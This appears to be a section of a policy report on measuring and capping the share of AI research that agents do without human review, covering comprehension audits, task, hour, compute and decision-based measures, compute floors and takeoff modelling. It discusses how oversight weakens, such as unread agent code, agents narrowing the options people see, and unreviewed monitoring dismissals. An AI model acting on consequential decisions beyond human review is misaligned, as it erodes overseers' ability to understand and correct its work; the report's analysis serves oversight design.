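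Based on the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in March 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore came from longer changes. Reviewed changes with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, but they averaged about 770 lines. Reviewers seem to comment about as much on long changes as on short ones, so they give each line less attention as agents produce more.

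Human review was least common among the most prolific accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People formally reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Part of this drop comes from projects that joined the sample later, though. Among projects active in every quarter of the study, the rate in June 2026 was still 44%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the changes.

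These numbers are weaker evidence of how well reviewers understand the code than of how much they comment on it. A reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an automated reviewer has already caught the simple mistakes. The line counts also include software-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. Bodkin and colleagues did not measure whether more faults got through review. They say the trend only suggests reduced attention, though they cite earlier research in which projects with less participation in code review had more defects after release.

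Open-source projects also differ from the companies a cap would cover. For those companies, the public evidence on whether people read the code agents write consists mostly of remarks by staff. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon said that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These two accounts may not be typical of OpenAI. If they are, a cap that treated work as autonomous unless someone had read the code would count much of the company's agent work as autonomous.

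The same review rate gives less protection when agents write the code than it did when people wrote it. More than a fifth of accepted changes in the early 2024 sample had no formal review from a second person, but the person submitting a change had usually written the code and so understood at least what it was meant to do. When an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, there may be no person who understands even that.

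### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts without help from AI. Lin and colleagues had earlier argued that oversight becomes meaningless below some minimum level of human understanding, and had suggested periodic checks done without AI. The audit turns that suggestion into a procedure, with consequences for those who fail.

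An audit examines a "contribution", which is a completed experiment, a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or any other unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

The auditors first spend time inside the company learning its systems. They then follow the research as it happens, watching for warning signs such as a team's output rising while its review comments become rarer. They select some contributions because of warning signs and others at random, and study the code, records and results without telling the team. If they decide to pursue a contribution further, they call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare.

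The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles an oral exam. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to produce answers. Together, the members must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed. Good familiarity with the findings and analysis is enough. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

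The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures lead to heavier penalties, such as withdrawing the team's earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile. If the meeting does not take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.

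Bodkin and colleagues show where they would draw the line with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team's system picks the best version of a model from many experiments. The team lead says that the system ignores experiments that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, it turns out that the system fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished experiment could win. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every change to the code. In the other case, an engineer reruns a test that gave a strange result and wrongly takes the second run as proof that the result is sound. He passes, with recommendations, because he can say what he did and what he doesn't know. An audit of this kind tests whether people understand the work, so it can pass work that contains a mistake.

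The number of audits determines how likely they are to expose a problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance D of finding at least one failure is

D = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A 99% chance of finding at least one failing contribution takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial of at least 22 audits, which two auditors could complete in about three months. They estimate that it would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, excluding initial training and arranging access.

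### Using audits to count reviewed work

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit to pass or fail individual contributions, regardless of what share of the work agents do. A lab could have agents write 95% of its code and still pass every audit. A cap, by contrast, allows work that nobody understands as long as there isn't too much of it. If auditors could examine everything, a cap on unreviewed work would be largely unnecessary. But at about 45 auditor hours per audit, they can examine only a sample, so the role left for audits is to correct the share that a company reports.

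Suppose people do 20% of a lab's research and agents do 80%, and the lab reports that people reviewed three quarters of the agents' work. The unreviewed quarter is 20% of all the research, so the lab reports an autonomous share of 20%. If random audits then show that nobody understood a quarter of the work reported as reviewed, another 15% of the total counts as autonomous, and the share rises to 35%. Under a 30% cap, the lab would be in breach even though its reported share was within the limit. The lab could still keep a simple record of who read what, and audits would test how reliable that record is.

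Estimating the failure rate precisely takes far more audits than finding a single failure. If 2 out of 22 random audits fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 29%. In the example, that would place the lab's autonomous share between 21% and 37%, too wide a range to enforce a 30% cap. To estimate a failure rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, auditors would need nearly 300 audits. If each audit takes as long as Bodkin and colleagues expect, that is about 13,000 hours, or some 26 full-time auditors for a quarter. A company the size of Anthropic could pay for this, but few people have the expertise, and the total would grow with each company covered.

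Only randomly selected audits could support such an estimate, because auditors who follow warning signs will find a higher failure rate than is typical. The audits would also have to give large contributions more weight than small ones. Otherwise, a lab could offset one very large project that nobody understands with dozens of minor projects that somebody does understand.

A conditional pass also complicates classification. Auditors may give one when the person who understood a system has left the company and the rest of the team doesn't yet understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that two months is a reasonable time to rebuild that knowledge for an important system. Whoever sets a cap would have to decide whether work that met the standard when the lab first used it becomes autonomous once the last person who understood it leaves. If it does, a lab's autonomous share could rise during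 a wave of resignations even if its agents did nothing new.

Nobody has run a comprehension audit at a frontier lab, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They want two auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time, but they do not know whether the auditors will. A trial that found few gaps in understanding would not show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions.

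Linking audits to a cap would also increase the pressure on staff to fake understanding. The proposal depends on staff being able to admit what they don't know without penalty. A failed audit already delays a release. If it also raised the company's legal autonomous share, one engineer's "I don't know" could help push the lab over its limit, and managers would have a stronger reason to coach staff before the auditors arrived. Bodkin and colleagues would counter this with short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and protection against retaliation. These measures would probably make faking harder, but they would not remove the pressure to try.

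## Measuring the share by tasks and by working hours

Once a lab knows which work nobody reviewed, it can calculate that work's share of its research by counting tasks, estimating how many hours the tasks would take people, or recording the hours that agents and people actually spent. These measures can differ by more than fifty percentage points for the same week's work.

In a hypothetical lab, agents finish 700 tasks in a week, each of which would take a person one hour. The agents run for 9,300 hours in total, because the lab starts several copies on each task and keeps only the best result. People finish another 300 tasks that take ten hours each. In this simplified example, nobody reviews the agents' work, so all of it is autonomous.

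| Measure | Agents | People | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Human-equivalent hours | 700 | 3,000 | 19% |
| Hours worked | 9,300 | 3,000 | 76% |

The lab would need people to review 200 of the agents' tasks to meet a 50% cap on tasks, and about 240 to meet a 50% cap on hours worked. If the cap applied to human-equivalent hours instead, the agents could do more than four times as much unreviewed work as they do now.

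The measures use the same formula with different weights. Let a be 1 for a task whose result nobody reviewed and 0 for any other task, and let w be the task's weight. The share is then

S = Σ(w × a) / Σw

A task count gives every task a weight of 1. Measuring by human-equivalent hours weights each task by the time a skilled person would have needed, and measuring by hours worked weights it by the time the agents or people spent, including failed attempts. The shares in the example differ so much because the people's tasks are ten times as long as the agents', and because the agents run for about 13 hours to do what a person does in one.

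### Counting tasks

A lab can count the tasks it completes, using records such as work tickets and accepted code changes. Or it can take a fixed list of the kinds of task that AI research involves and count how many of them agents do. Epoch AI means the second method when it suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that are automated. On a list of 60 kinds of task, each kind that agents do adds 1.7 percentage points to the share, whether they do it twice a week or ten thousand times. This count measures how widely agents are used across the research process, but not how much unreviewed work they produce.

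The share of tasks also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It made finer divisions where a task requires research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about when AI will be able to do such work. Dividing tasks this way is sensible for forecasting, but it can change the measured share. If agents do 15 of 60 kinds of task, their share is 25%. Splitting five of the remaining tasks into three each lowers it to 21%, even though the work is the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that other levels of detail are possible.

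Tasks have no natural size, so a lab can partly control a share based on completed tasks by choosing how to divide its work. Correcting a typo in a chart and designing a new training method, for example, each count as one task. A cap on this share would also encourage the lab to have people review the agents' shortest tasks first, since reviewing a short task takes less effort than reviewing a long one and lowers the share by just as much.

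It can also be hard to decide who did a task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A task count would have to assign each of these tasks to either the agent or the person. An intervention is also not necessarily a review, since a researcher might correct an agent's approach in the second hour and then use the final result without reading it.

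If tasks were weighted by importance, fixing a typo would count for less than working on a training method. In its January 2026 *Economic Index*, Anthropic weighted tasks by their importance in the job and by how often Claude succeeded at them to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could perform. Importance weights could help a cap too, if people could agree on them. But weighting by success would be a mistake, because unreviewed work that agents often get wrong would count for less than work they do well.

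Task categories are more useful for showing where agents work. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes) its research agents produced between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. All categories then grew, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small part of the total. To calculate agents' share of the work in each category, OpenAI would also need to measure how much of it people did.

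### Estimating human-equivalent hours

The most reliable way to measure how long a task takes a person is to have a skilled person do it. Researchers do this for benchmarks, but a lab that did it for every task would lose the benefit of using agents. It could instead ask the engineer who supervised the work, or a model, to estimate the time. Anthropic has Claude estimate how long a task would take a person working alone, according to a passage quoted by UNLEASH (2026), a human-resources news outlet. OpenAI also sorts its agents' tasks by the estimated time a person would take. A model could estimate thousands of tasks a day at little cost, but under a cap, a company's own model would help determine how much more the company could use it.

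Errors in these estimates have a large effect on the share. If the agents' tasks in the example would really take a person two hours each, the share is 32% instead of 19%. If they would take half an hour each, it is 10%.

Some estimates may be off by much more. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, or 8,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If the example lab's agents did the same work in the same week, without review, its autonomous share would rise from 19% to 74%. If the engineer had estimated two years, the share would rise to 61%.

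It is also unclear whether those hours should count in full. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. Nobody was going to assign an engineer to spend four years on them, so human-equivalent hours are a poor measure of their importance to the company's research. A lab can look highly automated by this measure if its agents do a lot of tedious work that it had previously left undone.

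Human-equivalent hours have no clear meaning for work that a person might never complete. Nobody knows how long a person would take to match Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's training-code task. The same problem arises with the company's weak-supervisor project, where agents closed 97% of the gap and two researchers closed 23% in a week, working about 80 hours between them. Scaling up the researchers' hours in proportion would put the agents' result at about 340 human hours, but the rest of the gap may be much harder to close than the first 23%.

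A rule would need a default value for such cases. A default of zero would leave the work that people may be least able to check out of the numerator. A high fixed value would be arbitrary too, but it would give the lab a reason to have people examine the work.

A company could skip the individual tasks and ask its staff how much more they produce with AI. If AI lets people produce m times as much as they could alone, its contribution to the total in human-equivalent hours is

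1 − 1/m

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, which implies an AI contribution of 75%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that by the autumn, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, which would make the contribution 92%. Both percentages are upper limits on the autonomous share, because people direct and review much of this work.

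These figures may also be too high. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff reported, and it cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, while the company's progress since October 2025, measured by benchmark scores, has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff could still be right about their own productivity, since progress also depends on computing power and on work that AI speeds up less. If the real multiple were 3 instead of 12, AI's contribution would be 67% instead of 92%.

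Giving outsiders more access would help only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an inspector who saw all of it might still fail to settle on one number.

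### Recording hours worked

Counting hours requires less judgement than counting tasks. Software can record when each agent starts and stops, and a company can take people's hours from time records or assume a standard working day.

The clearest published figure of this kind comes from OpenAI, whose research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours as a day. Agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76%, the same as in the example. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked, so their share was below 50%. If nobody had reviewed the agents' work, OpenAI would have gone from meeting a 50% cap to far exceeding it over the summer.

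The autonomous share was presumably lower than 76%, because people did review some of the work. The figure also depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and leaving out their hours would raise the agents' share unless their agents' hours were left out too. If the eight-hour day is an assumption and staff work ten hours, the share falls to 71%. But it could also be higher, because OpenAI's data miss some use of coding agents.

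Anthropic's published numbers suggest a much higher ratio. Mint reports about 30,000 agents on the company's busiest platform in August. If they all ran around the clock, they worked about 5 million hours a week. Even if 5,000 people at Anthropic each spent 40 hours a week on AI R&D, agents would account for 96% of the hours, or about 25 for every human hour. Yet Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D that month, according to the company's own index.

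Anthropic may use far more agents than OpenAI, but differences in counting could explain part of the gap. An agent can start subagents to handle parts of its task, and it can spend hours waiting for a training job to finish. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents its researchers run at once. A cap on hours worked would need rules for counting subagents and waiting time, or companies could report very different shares for similar work.

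Even with such rules, agent-hours can rise or fall without any change in the research. If the example lab started half as many copies on each task and got the same results, its share would fall from 76% to 61%. If it instead used another 2,000 agent-hours to check the agents' code for faults, its share would rise to 79%, because review by another AI does not count as human review. A cap on hours worked would therefore discourage these checks, even if they made the research safer.

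The amount of work done in an agent-hour also varies. When Claude traced the fault that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, each hour it spent replaced 8 to 12 human hours. In the example, about 13 agent-hours replace one human hour. As agents improve, a lab could have them do far more research within the same limit on hours.

### Shares of code

AI companies more often publish the share of their code that AI writes. These figures usually count lines of code rather than tasks. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 covers lines merged into production. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which matter a great deal in research.

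Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because its system for identifying Claude's code has gaps, and some of the remaining code comes from other software rather than people. The company's other numbers support this. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If 20% of that had been written by hand, engineers would have been typing about 60% more code than before they had coding agents. If they typed only as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be nearly 88%. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

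AI generates 50% of new code at Google, according to a figure from its parent company, Alphabet, that Chan and colleagues cite. This does not show that Google automates its AI research less than Anthropic does. Alphabet gave the figure on an earnings call about the last quarter of 2025, several months before Anthropic released its figure, and much of Google's code is unrelated to AI research. The companies may also attribute code differently when a person and a model both work on it.

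Lines of code would be a poor basis for a cap. The agents' share rises when an agent writes a long program where a short one would do. The measure can also miss work such as deciding what to train next, which may involve no code, and it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code.

OpenAI's *The work now within reach* repeats the company's workday ratio as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing. Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to publish high figures like this one, but a cap would give them a reason to report low ones. Today's voluntary figures may therefore be a poor guide to what they would report to a regulator.

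### Researchers' time and research spending

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers divide their time. Software would record their screens, and an AI system would sort the recordings into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation.

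This would provide the human hours for a measure based on hours worked, and could also be used to check a lab's claims about review. If the example lab reported that people had reviewed all 700 of the agents' tasks, but the software recorded only 30 hours of reviewing that week, the reviews would have averaged less than three minutes per task.

The proposal has several limitations. Time spent on a task does not measure how well someone did it, and a tired reviewer may take longer but notice less. The software cannot record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home. Results are hard to combine across people who have different skills and work on different problems, and a company might change its priorities for reasons unrelated to AI. Chan and colleagues also expect privacy concerns, though they think AI will make the tracking itself easier.

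The other proposal measures how much of a company's research budget goes to computing power:

Capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

As AI takes over work from people, spending on compute should grow relative to spending on pay. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly feasible because companies already keep most of the necessary accounts and tax rules include a standard definition of R&D.

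The main weakness of the capital share is that computing costs can rise for reasons other than automation, such as higher prices, waste or larger training runs. Suppose the people in the example cost $250 an hour, or $750,000 for the week. Anthropic's 800-hour project used $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, the agents add about $209,000, and the capital share is 22%. If the lab also starts a $5 million training run that week, the share rises to 87%, even though its agents do the same work.

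Spending on agents alone would be closer to what a cap is meant to limit, but a company's average could stay fairly low while one team relied almost entirely on agents. Use varies widely among researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If each researcher costs $2,000 a day, agents make up about 23% of the combined cost for the median researcher and 78% at the 90th percentile.

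### Which measure suits a cap

Human-equivalent hours are the least bad of these measures for a cap meant to limit how much of the research goes unreviewed. Neither running more copies of an agent nor splitting a ten-hour task into ten shorter ones changes the total. A lab close to its limit would also have a reason to review the agents' largest tasks, because reviewing one forty-hour task would lower the share as much as reviewing forty one-hour tasks.

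The estimates would have to come from a common method that companies do not control. An agency could set standard times for common tasks and check them by having skilled people do a random sample of the tasks without AI. The agency would also have to allow for error. If the estimates for agents' work could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the example lab's share lies somewhere between 10% and 32%. The agency could then confirm that the lab meets a 50% cap, but could not tell whether it meets a 20% cap.

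Hours worked are better for tracking how quickly a company's use of agents is growing. OpenAI's ratio more than tripled over the summer if it was still below 1 at the end of May, and measuring that increase didn't require estimating the difficulty of any task. Total hours also give a rough idea of how much agent activity the company needs to monitor.

Task counts work best when a regulator wants to know which kinds of research work the agents have taken over. The example lab's 19% could include nearly all of its safety testing if those tests were among the 700 short tasks. Only a separate count for each kind of work would show this.

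## Measuring the share by compute and by decisions

A lab could measure the autonomous share by compute, or by the decisions that direct the research. Counting tasks or working hours doesn't measure how much of the lab's computing power the agents control. An agent that spends an hour setting up one large experiment can use more hardware than a hundred agents correcting typos.

### Agents, experiments and the main training run

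Some of a lab's R&D compute runs the agents as they read, plan and write code. Some of it runs experiments, such as training a small model on filtered data to see whether it gets better at mathematics. The rest goes to the main training run, which produces the next frontier model.

Suppose the example lab uses 100 units of R&D compute in a month. Running the agents takes 10 units, the experiments they start take 30, the experiments people start take 20, and the main training run takes 40. As before, nobody reviews the agents' work. The autonomous share is 10% if only the compute that runs the agents counts, and 40% if their experiments count too. If the lab also leaves the main training run out of the total, the share is 40 units out of 60, or 67%.

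The 10% figure roughly indicates how much agent activity the lab has to monitor, but it is a poor measure of how much research the agents direct. It also falls whenever models need less compute to run. If the lab's agents needed half as much compute, the share would drop to about 5%, even if they did the same research and started the same experiments.

It can be unclear whether an experiment run by an agent should count as the agent's or a person's. A researcher might ask an agent to find the best cut-off for the training-data filter, and the agent might then launch 200 runs. The lab's software can record that an agent submitted the jobs, but not who had the idea. IFP's proposed ratio compares compute for AI-designed experiments with compute for human-designed ones, so it depends on who designed each experiment. If the agents designed everything they started, the ratio in the example is 30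 to 20, and agents account for 60% of experiment compute. If people designed two thirds of the agents' experiments, the agents' part falls to 10 units out of 50, or 20%.

A cap on unreviewed work would need a different definition of autonomous work, because a person can design an experiment and never look at the result. If researchers reviewed the results of half of the agents' experiments, measured by compute, the autonomous share of all R&D compute would fall from 40% to 25%, regardless of who designed the experiments.

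The size of the main training run can determine whether the lab complies. In a month with no such run, the total is 60 units and the share is 67%. With a run twice as large as in the example, the total is 140 units and the share is 29%. Under a 50% cap, the lab would comply while training a frontier model and breach the cap between runs, even if its agents did the same work throughout. Leaving the run out of the total prevents these swings. However, if an agent started and managed the run without review, the true share would be 80 units out of 100, and leaving the run out would omit the agent's largest single use of compute. A regulator could exclude the run from the compute total and count the choice to start it as a decision.

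Running agents and training models also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the graded results, so during training it behaves much like a working agent. If 15 of the 40 units in the main run went to such attempts and the lab counted that compute as running agents, the autonomous share would rise from 40% to 55%. A model practising on exercises isn't doing research, so a rule should classify this compute as training. Agents that write training data for a later model are a harder case, because choosing what that model learns from is part of AI research.

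### What companies report

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide their compute among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. They rate this moderately to highly feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan large training runs months ahead. Software could label each job as it enters the computing cluster, and a second program could sort the logs of internal agents.

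Under this scheme, a shift of compute towards internal use would suggest that a company is automating more of its research, especially if service to customers isn't growing as fast. But the categories don't separate experiments started by agents from those started by people. The example lab's report would show the 10 units that run agents and the 50 that go to experiments, which is not enough to calculate the 40% or the 67%.

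Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or of how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. According to IFP, the California and New York laws on frontier AI require companies to publish their safety frameworks, but not details specific to automated research.

Companies may resist sharing more data. Chan and colleagues consider compute data highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors, and many companies stopped disclosing the compute behind their largest training runs in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, with perhaps only industry totals published. The confidential reports could help enforce a cap on one company, but the industry totals could not. IFP thinks the commercial concerns are manageable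 and prefers publication.

### How the compute floors work

AI Futures Project proposes compute floors set as percentages of all the compute a company has, including what it uses to serve customers. In the group's example, 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for the final training of new models, experiments, and the agents that work on capabilities. A company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to nonprofits that do such research.

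Either floor could slow progress if it were high enough. The group combines them so that companies can keep earning revenue while they do more safety research. The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of that 5% on capabilities. It would rise to 25% once the rules were producing useful safety work. Auditors would check whether research was published, so they would not have to judge what counts as safety research. The government would adjust both floors based on the measured capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones.

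The customer floor needs two further rules, so the group would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data. Otherwise, a company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with the company's own models, and buy the data back. It could also train on its records of customers' conversations.

Suppose the example lab uses another 100 units a month to serve customers, for a total of 200, and spends all its R&D compute on capabilities. Under the floors, 140 units go to customers, 50 to published safety research and 10 to capabilities. If the lab cuts each use of capabilities compute in proportion, it has 1 unit for running agents, 3 for their experiments, 2 for people's experiments and 4 for training. The agents' share of capabilities compute is still 40%. The floors have cut human and automated research by the same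 proportion, without improving review of the agents' work.

The lab does not have to cut every use of compute by the same proportion. It could give all 10 units to agents and their experiments, or it could switch the agents off, since people can think and write code with very little compute. Both choices satisfy the floors, so scarce compute might lead some labs to rely more on people, but it could equally lead them to let agents choose the few experiments they can still run.

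### What the models project

AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the floors with its AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over research. The project assumed that the floors begin when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute on capabilities research. On that assumption, the example lab's capabilities research shrinks to a fifth of its former size rather than a tenth. In the model, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak.

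A post on the forum LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the same model to estimate that cutting R&D compute to a tenth would slow progress by a median factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before Automated Coder, the median is about 5. This corresponds to the example lab's cut if its safety research does nothing for capabilities, though the post does not estimate the effect of the floors themselves.

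The slowdown is smaller than tenfold because a company keeps what it has already built. The post measures capability by effective training compute, E, which is the compute a company has put into training, adjusted for the quality of its software. E grows each year by T × S, where T is the amount of training the hardware does in a year and S is the efficiency of the software. Cutting T to a tenth immediately makes E grow a tenth as fast. But software keeps improving, which raises the value of each remaining unit of compute, and growth partly recovers until E is growing at the same rate as S. Software also improves more slowly than before, because the company can run fewer experiments. The slowdown, N, then settles at

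N = (r × 10^b)^(1 / (1 + b))

Here r is the factor by which research effort falls, and b measures how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. N is close to r when b is close to zero, and approaches 10 as b becomes very large. For example, if the cut reduced research effort to a quarter (r = 4) and b were 1, progress would be about 6.3 times slower.

The estimate depends heavily on how much software progress relies on experiments, and that figure comes from a poll of AI researchers. The greatest uncertainty is how fast software is improving now. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, so it may underestimate the slowdown if some new capabilities require a company to start training from scratch.

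In the simulations, the slowdown varies little with the capability of the models, from about 5.2 to 6 times. This helps explain why most of the delay from a constant limit comes early. If progress is 6 times slower, a stage that would have taken 12 months takes 72, which adds 60 months, while a later stage that would have taken 2 months takes 12, which adds only 10.

The floors also leave a large reserve of compute that companies could quickly redirect. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, the international agreement that AI Futures Project favours. While an agreement holds back capabilities research, companies and countries accumulate hardware and banned software techniques, and a single defector could use them to advance extremely fast. If the floors lapsed, the example lab could raise its capabilities compute from 10 units to 200 without buying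 more chips. AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute is dangerous when an international agreement collapses, but thinks safeguards against this matter less for a domestic rule. It expects US regulation to gain at most about a year unless China also regulates.

### Counting decisions

Compute is an imperfect measure of the share because a decision that uses little compute can matter more than one that uses a lot. For example, changing the cut-off on the training-data filter uses almost no compute but affects what the next model learns.

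Suppose the example lab keeps a list of consequential decisions, such as starting the main training run, moving compute between teams and releasing a model. In one month, agents make one of the 20 decisions on the list, so the autonomous share is 5%. The lab's software also records 10,000 settings for experiments, such as how many examples a model sees at each training step. Agents choose 9,000 of them, so counting settings gives a share of 90%.

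Combining the two lists would not help. Agents would then have made 9,001 of 10,020 choices, or 89.8%. If they took over all 20 consequential decisions, the share would rise only to 90.0%. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with measures of automation in general. People might still be needed for only one research activity, such as setting the direction. Automating that activity could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the figures.

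The short list has the opposite weakness. Each decision moves the share by five percentage points, so the result depends heavily on who is said to have made each one. Chan and colleagues propose a survey, perhaps built into the approval process for major decisions, that asks how AI was involved. It could ask, for example, whether the AI supplied the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, pointed out a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The survey would also ask what oversight people exercised.

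In the example lab, people signed off on 19 of the 20 decisions. If they adopted an agent's recommendation unchanged in 12 of these cases without looking at the evidence for it, the autonomous share is 13 out of 20, or 65%, including the one decision nobody signed off on. Chan and colleagues expect that researchers could understate AI's involvement to protect their reputations. They also suggest that companies list the actions agents may take without approval, such as changing production code, starting training runs or deploying models. An inspector could compare this list with the survey, though written permissions may differ from what staff allow in practice.

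### What makes a decision consequential

Chan and colleagues leave companies to define which decisions are high-stakes. Three criteria would settle many cases, and a decision could count as consequential if it met any one of them:

- **Reversibility:** the lab could not undo the decision and its effects within a week.
- **Cost:** the decision commits at least 1% of the month's R&D compute.
- **Effect on the next model:** the decision changes what the next frontier model learns, or how people test or control it.

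The time limit and the percentage are arbitrary, but a cost threshold keeps the list short. With a threshold of 1%, no more than 100 decisions a month can qualify on cost alone. The table applies the criteria to some decisions an agent might make.

| Decision | Hard to undo | At least 1% of compute | Affects the next model | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the main training run | No, if stopped early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
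| Choose a setting for one small experiment | No | No | No | No |
| Use the stricter filter in the main run | Yes, once training ends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restart a crashed run from a saved copy | No | No | No | No |
| Launch 3,000 small experiments on one question | No | Only together | Not directly | Yes, if added together |
| Let a new model work as a research agent | Yes, once others use its work | No | Yes | Yes |
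| Discard 35 of 40 research ideas | No | No | Unknown | Unclear |

An agent's choice of cut-off for the filter has no lasting effect while the filter runs only on a small test model. The choice starts to matter when the lab adopts the filter for the main run, so the lab should record the decision then.

Restarting a crashed run is routine if the agent changes nothing. But to prevent another crash, the agent might skip a batch of data or lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Either change affects what the model learns. Counting every such adjustment could add dozens of decisions per run, and waiting for a person could leave an expensive cluster idle overnight. A sensible compromise is to have people approve a range of adjustments in advance and count only those outside it.

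A criterion based on how much compute each job uses can miss small experiments. The example lab's agents could use all 30 of their units for experiments on 3,000 jobs of 0.01 units each. The rule should therefore add up the compute used by jobs that investigate the same question. Deciding where one question ends and another begins takes some judgement, but less than rating the importance of each job.

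The criteria work worst when an agent narrows the choices that people see. Suppose it ranks 40 research ideas and shows a team only its top five. The team makes the formal decision, and anyone could open the file containing the other 35 ideas, but the agent has done most of the choosing. Labs have a reason to hand over this work. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Having people review a random sample of the rejected ideas would reveal more than adding the 35 rejections to the count of decisions.

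Decisions to do nothing pose a similar problem. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring flags tens of thousands of transcripts that never reach a person. If each dismissal counted as a decision, the other decisions on the list would barely affect the share. It would make more sense to count the choice of rule for which transcripts people see, because that choice affects how people control the agents.

A 50% cap is a poor fit even for a good list of consequential decisions. It would allow agents to make 10 of the example lab's 20 decisions without review, and those 10 could include starting the main training run and releasing the model. A regulator could instead require human review of every decision this important.

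### The example lab under each measure

The table collects the example lab's results, assuming every week of the month is like the one in the earlier example. The last column gives the smallest amount of agents' work that people would have to review to bring the share down to 50%.

| What the lab measures | Autonomous share | Under a 50% cap | Review needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 70% | In breach | 200 tasks a week |
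| Human-equivalent hours | 19% | Complies | None |
| Hours worked | 76% | In breach | About 240 tasks a week |
| Spending on agents and staff | 22% | Complies | None |
| All R&D compute, counting only running agents | 10% | Complies | None |
| All R&D compute, counting agents and their experiments | 40% | Complies | None |
| R&D compute without the main run, counting agents and their experiments | 67% | In breach | Experiments using 10 units a month |
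| Experiment compute only | 60% | In breach | Experiments using 5 units a month |
| Consequential decisions | 5% | Complies | None |
| All settings | 90% | In breach | 4,000 settings a month |

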